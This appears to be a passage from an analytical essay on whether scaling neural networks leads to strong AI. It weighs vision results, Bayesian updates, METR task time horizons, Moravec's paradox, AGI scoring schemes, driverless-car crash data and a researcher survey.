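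Money helps less when the data don't exist. A new employee may have to learn a company's unusual procedure from two examples, and a robot in a damaged building can't practise there a thousand times first. Strong AI would have to manage such work, and a system that always needed thousands of examples would fail at it however cheap computing became. Chollet's emphasis on efficient learning matters most in these cases.

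A system that needed a great many pictures to train may still learn new things quickly afterwards. Zhai's largest network, for example, did well on ImageNet with only ten labelled examples of each kind of object. People also draw on years of seeing when they learn to recognise a new object. The number of examples a trained system needs for an unfamiliar task is therefore a better guide to whether inefficiency threatens the route to strong AI than the number of pictures used to train it beforehand.

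## What success or failure at vision says about strong AI

A machine that matched people at every visual task would settle the vision claim, but people would still disagree about strong AI, because many critics of scaling never doubted that networks could learn to see. Marcus's criticism, for instance, was about abstract thought, not perception. Success at vision should change our minds about scaling only to the extent that it would be unlikely if the rival views were true.

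### How much one success should count

Bayes' rule gives a way to work this out. For each view, we multiply our belief in it by the chance it gave to what happened, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. In this example, what happened is that scaled-up networks learned to see well. All the numbers are illustrative:

| View | Belief before | Chance of success at vision on this view | Product | Belief after |
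|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling goes all the way to strong AI | 20% | 90% | 18% | 31% |
| Scaling masters vision but not everything | 40% | 90% | 36% | 62% |
| Scaling falls short even at vision | 40% | 10% | 4% | 7% |

The products add up to 58%, and dividing each one by 58% gives the last column. The probability that scaling leads to strong AI rises by about half. The probability that scaling masters vision and then stalls rises in the same proportion, so it is still twice as high. More success at vision can't show which of the two is right, because we would expect it in either case.

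The result depends a lot on how likely success was under the rival views. If it had been only 10% likely under each of them, belief that scaling can reach strong AI would have risen to 69%. Defenders of scaling can fairly point out that hand-designed features were still the standard method in 2012, so the success surprised much of the field. Critics who now regard perception as the easy part may not have thought so in 2010.

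The success so far, however, is narrower than the example assumes. Networks have come close to people at naming objects but not at understanding scenes. Someone who thinks scaling falls short at vision might still have given networks a 50% chance of succeeding at naming objects. Putting that number in the last row raises the probability that scaling goes all the way only from 20% to 24%.

A lasting failure at vision would be more informative than success, because strong AI has to be able to do visual work. With the original numbers, such a failure would cut the 20% estimate to about 5%. But the newest models are still improving at understanding scenes, so it is too early to call any current failure lasting.

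### What made naming objects easy to train

Object recognition had several advantages that other kinds of intellectual work lack:

| | Naming objects | Long plans | Learning on the job | Choosing what to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Over a million labelled photographs | Few complete records | Often one or two | Few, and all different |
| Right answer | Usually one | Many workable plans | Varies with the job | Experts disagree |
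| Time until the result is clear | None | Until the plan ends | Days or weeks | Months or years |
| Effect of a mistake | Confined to one picture | Changes every later step | May become a habit | May waste years |

Naming an object also takes only a glance, while the other kinds of work usually take much longer.

The last row matters because small error rates compound over a long plan. A network that names pictures with 99% accuracy gets about 99 out of 100 right, but a plan with 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of going right, succeeds only 37% of the time if the planner can't recover from mistakes. Planners can often notice and repair mistakes, but that takes a further skill that naming pictures doesn't require.

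Learning on the job is hard for a different reason. Companies usually freeze a model's weights before releasing it. Training it further on a new task changes weights that its older skills also depend on, so it can lose those skills unless the trainers mix in old examples. Instead of further training, many systems save notes and reread them later.

Developers can sometimes give other tasks the advantages that vision had. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or test whether code runs, so reinforcement learning can work on these tasks without human labels. Its success there is the best reply that defenders of scaling have to the objection that vision was a special case.

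### Mathematics, code and tasks that take days

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems whose answers can be marked right or wrong, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the current version of Tier 4, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI reports the best score at any effort setting.

Astra has also contributed to unsolved problems. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that bound to 240. OpenAI says Astra helped to lower it to 186. Finding such a proof takes far more than a glance, although mathematicians can check the result.

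METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take, then has the model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the model's success rate, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h were 12 hours and b were 1, the model would succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks.

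*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The last figure is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

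A week-long horizon does not mean that a model can do any job that takes a person a week. The tasks behind the older figures are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark them. The people timed on them were new to each task, so they worked more slowly than an employee who knows the system. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that the sample of people was small and biased, and that the tasks don't involve working with other people.

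Some of METR's new tasks need judgement, and the models did much worse on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks models can handle in the companies' real research are much shorter than the benchmarks suggest.

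Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* offers some evidence on the other side. It describes an 11-week METR investigation at Anthropic. METR's best guess was that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in its own research. Outsiders can't properly check the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public report. METR's estimate also covers only abilities that are easy to measure.

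We can add the progress in language, mathematics and code to the Bayesian example. Suppose this progress was 80% likely if scaling goes all the way, 30% likely if scaling masters vision but not everything, and 10% likely if scaling falls short even at vision. The probability that scaling goes all the way then rises from 31% to 56%, a larger increase than vision alone produced.

A critic can resist this by being more specific about where scaling stops. If scaling succeeds at whatever a program can check and stalls elsewhere, then success at mathematics and code was about as likely on the critic's view as on the enthusiast's. Raising the probability of that success on the critic's view from 30% to 80% gives a final belief of only 33%. People who adopt this view after seeing the results deserve less credit than people who predicted them, but the results on judgement fit it. The models also needed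 a new kind of training to reason well, so their success at mathematics is partly due to new ideas and not to scale.

### Good at mathematics, bad at pictures

The models' visual mistakes might be evidence against scaling, if success at vision is modest evidence for it. *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, an article in Understanding AI, argues that AI companies widely assume enough data and computing power will produce general intelligence, but that such intelligence may still be far away if new models are dramatically better at mathematics and code but only slightly better at understanding images. Understanding AI tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 in June 2026. Both could consistently solve many image problems that the best models could not solve a year earlier, but their geometric reasoning was about as good as a young child's.

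This counts against the idea that scaling raises a single general ability that improves performance everywhere. It is weaker evidence that the method can't work for pictures, since progress there may just be further behind. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, but were growing at similar rates. Closing that gap would take five to seven doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind. METR warns that the result for any single benchmark is noisy.

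Some visual skills have improved quickly. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 92.7% at locating items on a screen, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.84 out of 1 at transcribing sheet music, up from 0.19. A program can check both tasks against a correct answer. Models' visual skills may therefore be uneven mainly because some are easier to train and test, rather than because pictures are difficult for models in general.

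A more radical reply is that strong AI need not see at all, since people who are blind from birth clearly have general intelligence. They work as lawyers, programmers and scientists. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight to smallpox at about the age of one, became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge in 1711, a post Isaac Newton had held, and lectured on optics.

Blind people show that intelligence doesn't require sight, but a model that misreads pictures may lack more than sight. Blind people learn about space through touch, movement and hearing. Saunderson could have worked out from a description that a light bulb hanging behind a man would fall behind him. If a model gets that wrong in a photograph, it may have failed to see where the bulb is, or it may have a poor grasp of how objects are arranged in space. Only the first problem is comparable to blindness. Researchers could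 separate the two by describing the same scene to the model in words, with distances, and checking whether the mistake disappears.

Blind people also know that they can't see, so they ask for help or use another method. A model that misreads a chart and gives no sign of doubt is more dangerous than one that can't read charts at all. Strong AI as defined here must handle the full range of human intellectual work, which includes examining X-rays and engineering drawings. A machine that can't see could therefore be as intelligent as any blind person and still fall short of strong AI.

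### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests but couldn't perceive and move as well as a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has made these skills extremely good, and we use them without noticing how hard they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are not very good at it, so computers can match them more easily.

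If this is right, vision is the hardest part of building strong AI, and once a machine can see as well as a person, the rest should be easier. This is probably the best argument for treating vision as strong evidence about intelligence in general.

However, the order in which deep learning succeeded doesn't fit the theory very well. Networks named objects accurately years before language models could solve hard mathematics problems, although recognising objects is a far older skill. The supply of training material explains this order better. Labelled photographs were plentiful early on, and the method of rewarding models for correct reasoning came later. The supply of training material may also explain why models still struggle to follow a line through a tangle, since hardly anybody writes down how to do it.

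Moravec's theory fits memory better. Learning from experience is ancient, and even fruit flies can learn to avoid a smell, but current models still find it hard to keep learning after training. The supply of training material might also explain this difficulty. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need an ancient skill for which developers have plenty of examples and a reliable way to check success. If models stayed bad at that skill, Moravec's explanation would look much stronger.

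### How much of intelligence is vision?

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to measure how far AI is from the abilities of a well-educated adult. The team includes both Bengio and Marcus. It took ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and gave each 10 points. A system needs all 100 to count as an AGI:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
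|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are now old, but their unevenness is informative. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. A person who excelled at mathematics but remembered nothing from one day to the next would have a serious brain injury. Hendrycks and colleagues say that developers can hide such gaps, for example by giving a model an enormous amount of text to reread instead of a memory.

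Naming objects counts for very little in this scheme. Of the 10 points for vision, perception is worth 4, generating pictures and videos 3, visual reasoning 2 and scanning a complicated picture 1. Recognising objects, places and expressions is one of five skills that share the perception points. GPT-5 got half the points for perception and none for visual reasoning or scanning.

Working memory includes another 4 points for remembering what one sees and manipulating it mentally. A system with every ability except sight would therefore score at most 86, as would a blind professor. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable and recommend reporting the whole profile instead of the total. They compare a mind to an engine, whose power is limited by its weakest part.

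*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives the weakest parts more weight by rescoring the results with a geometric mean. This multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so one very low score greatly lowers the overall figure. GPT-5's vision score falls from about 40% to about 1%. This is reasonable if the parts of vision are useless without each other. But applying the same rule across all ten abilities would absurdly give a blind professor a score near zero.

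At the other extreme, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reduces the ten abilities to two dimensions and leaves vision and hearing out of both. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects more generally that the weights and the treatment of different senses are still a matter of choice, even though the theory of human abilities is well established. Whether poor vision counts against generality therefore depends partly on definitions. A more useful question is which jobs a particular visual weakness would prevent a machine from doing.

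### Driving as a field test

Driving is a job in which mistakes of vision can kill people. It also produces far more data than any laboratory test. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares its crashes with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

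| Crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes, while the benchmark predicts 58. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Injuries to pedestrians were 93% less frequent.

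The data come from Waymo, but they rest on legally required reports, and other researchers can download the list. Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, which favours Waymo, its advantage would still be about 74%, down from 82%. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 of the more serious crashes and found that another vehicle had rear-ended the Waymo in 48 of them. When Waymo's cars did make mistakes, they were usually too cautious.

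Waymo's crash figures don't show that its cars see better than people. Human crash figures include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, whereas a computer monitors every direction all the time. The comparison also leaves out motorways. Experts say the data reflect limited operating conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026).

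Waymo's cars also don't rely on pictures alone. They carry radar and lidar, which sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a reflection that returns after 200 billionths of a second has travelled about 60 metres, to an object 30 metres away and back. The car measures this distance directly, while a system with only a camera would have to infer it from a flat picture. Waymo also prepares detailed maps in advance, so the car has the expected positions of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights and can use more of its processing to detect what has changed or is moving.

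This supports the biology claim, because human drivers have nothing like lidar. It gives less support to the claim that simple networks can learn human-level vision, because the extra sensors and maps remove some of the hardest visual problems.

Tesla's cars are a better test of that claim because they drive with cameras and no lidar. This should be possible in principle, since people drive mainly by eye. But METR's 2025 comparison found that Tesla's self-driving was improving by only about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months, while software and reasoning were doubling every two to six months. In October 2026, Tesla moved the end of its robotaxi hours in Austin from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. According to the Los Angeles Times, Elon Musk said the service didn't run later because the company was trying to avoid "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Lidar emits its own light, so darkness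 affects it much less. One remark by Musk is weak evidence, and human drivers also run over cats at night, but it suggests that Tesla had not yet solved the problem with cameras alone.

Some of Waymo's remaining failures have little to do with sight. In January 2026 one of its cars stopped for a school bus in Austin and prompted a remote worker to check whether the bus had active signals. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Waymo cars have committed other school bus violations, most of them after a software fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the American road safety regulator is therefore investigating whether the fix worked. Waymo says it has received no citations for such violations since March 2026.

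A school bus is large, yellow and covered in flashing lights, and a new driver needs to be told only once when to stop for one. Waymo had to recall more than 3,000 vehicles to update their software for the same rule, and the update may not have been enough. Driving shows that machines can be much safer than people at a difficult visual job long before they learn new rules as easily as people do.

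### What researchers expect

In the most relevant survey, published in a March 2025 report, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asked 475 people whether scaling up current approaches was likely to achieve AGI. According to Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

The panel behind the report took computer vision into account. According to The Decoder, there had been impressive breakthroughs in processing speech and images, but the panel's researchers thought that AI systems still struggled with long-term planning, couldn't learn continually and lacked the kind of memory people have for events. Their position was close to the view in the Bayesian example that scaling is enough for vision but not for everything.

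The respondents were not a random sample of AI researchers. According to van der Weij, who summarised the survey on the forum LessWrong, 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies. Academics rarely have enough computing power to train the largest models, which may make them less impressed by scaling or less familiar with its latest results. People in companies know those results better but have money at stake. The survey also predates GPT-5 and later developments, so some respondents may have changed their minds.

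Landymore's headline calls scaling a "dead end", which goes further than the question. Someone could think that scaling alone won't be enough and still expect the first strong AI to be a very large deep network with one or two new ideas.

The question was also about whether scaling was likely to succeed, not how it compared with other approaches. A researcher who gave scaling a 30% chance, new learning principles 20% and brain emulation 5% would have answered "unlikely" along with the majority, while still considering scaling the most plausible of the three routes. The survey is good evidence that most of these researchers doubted that scaling would be enough, but it doesn't show how many had a better route in mind.
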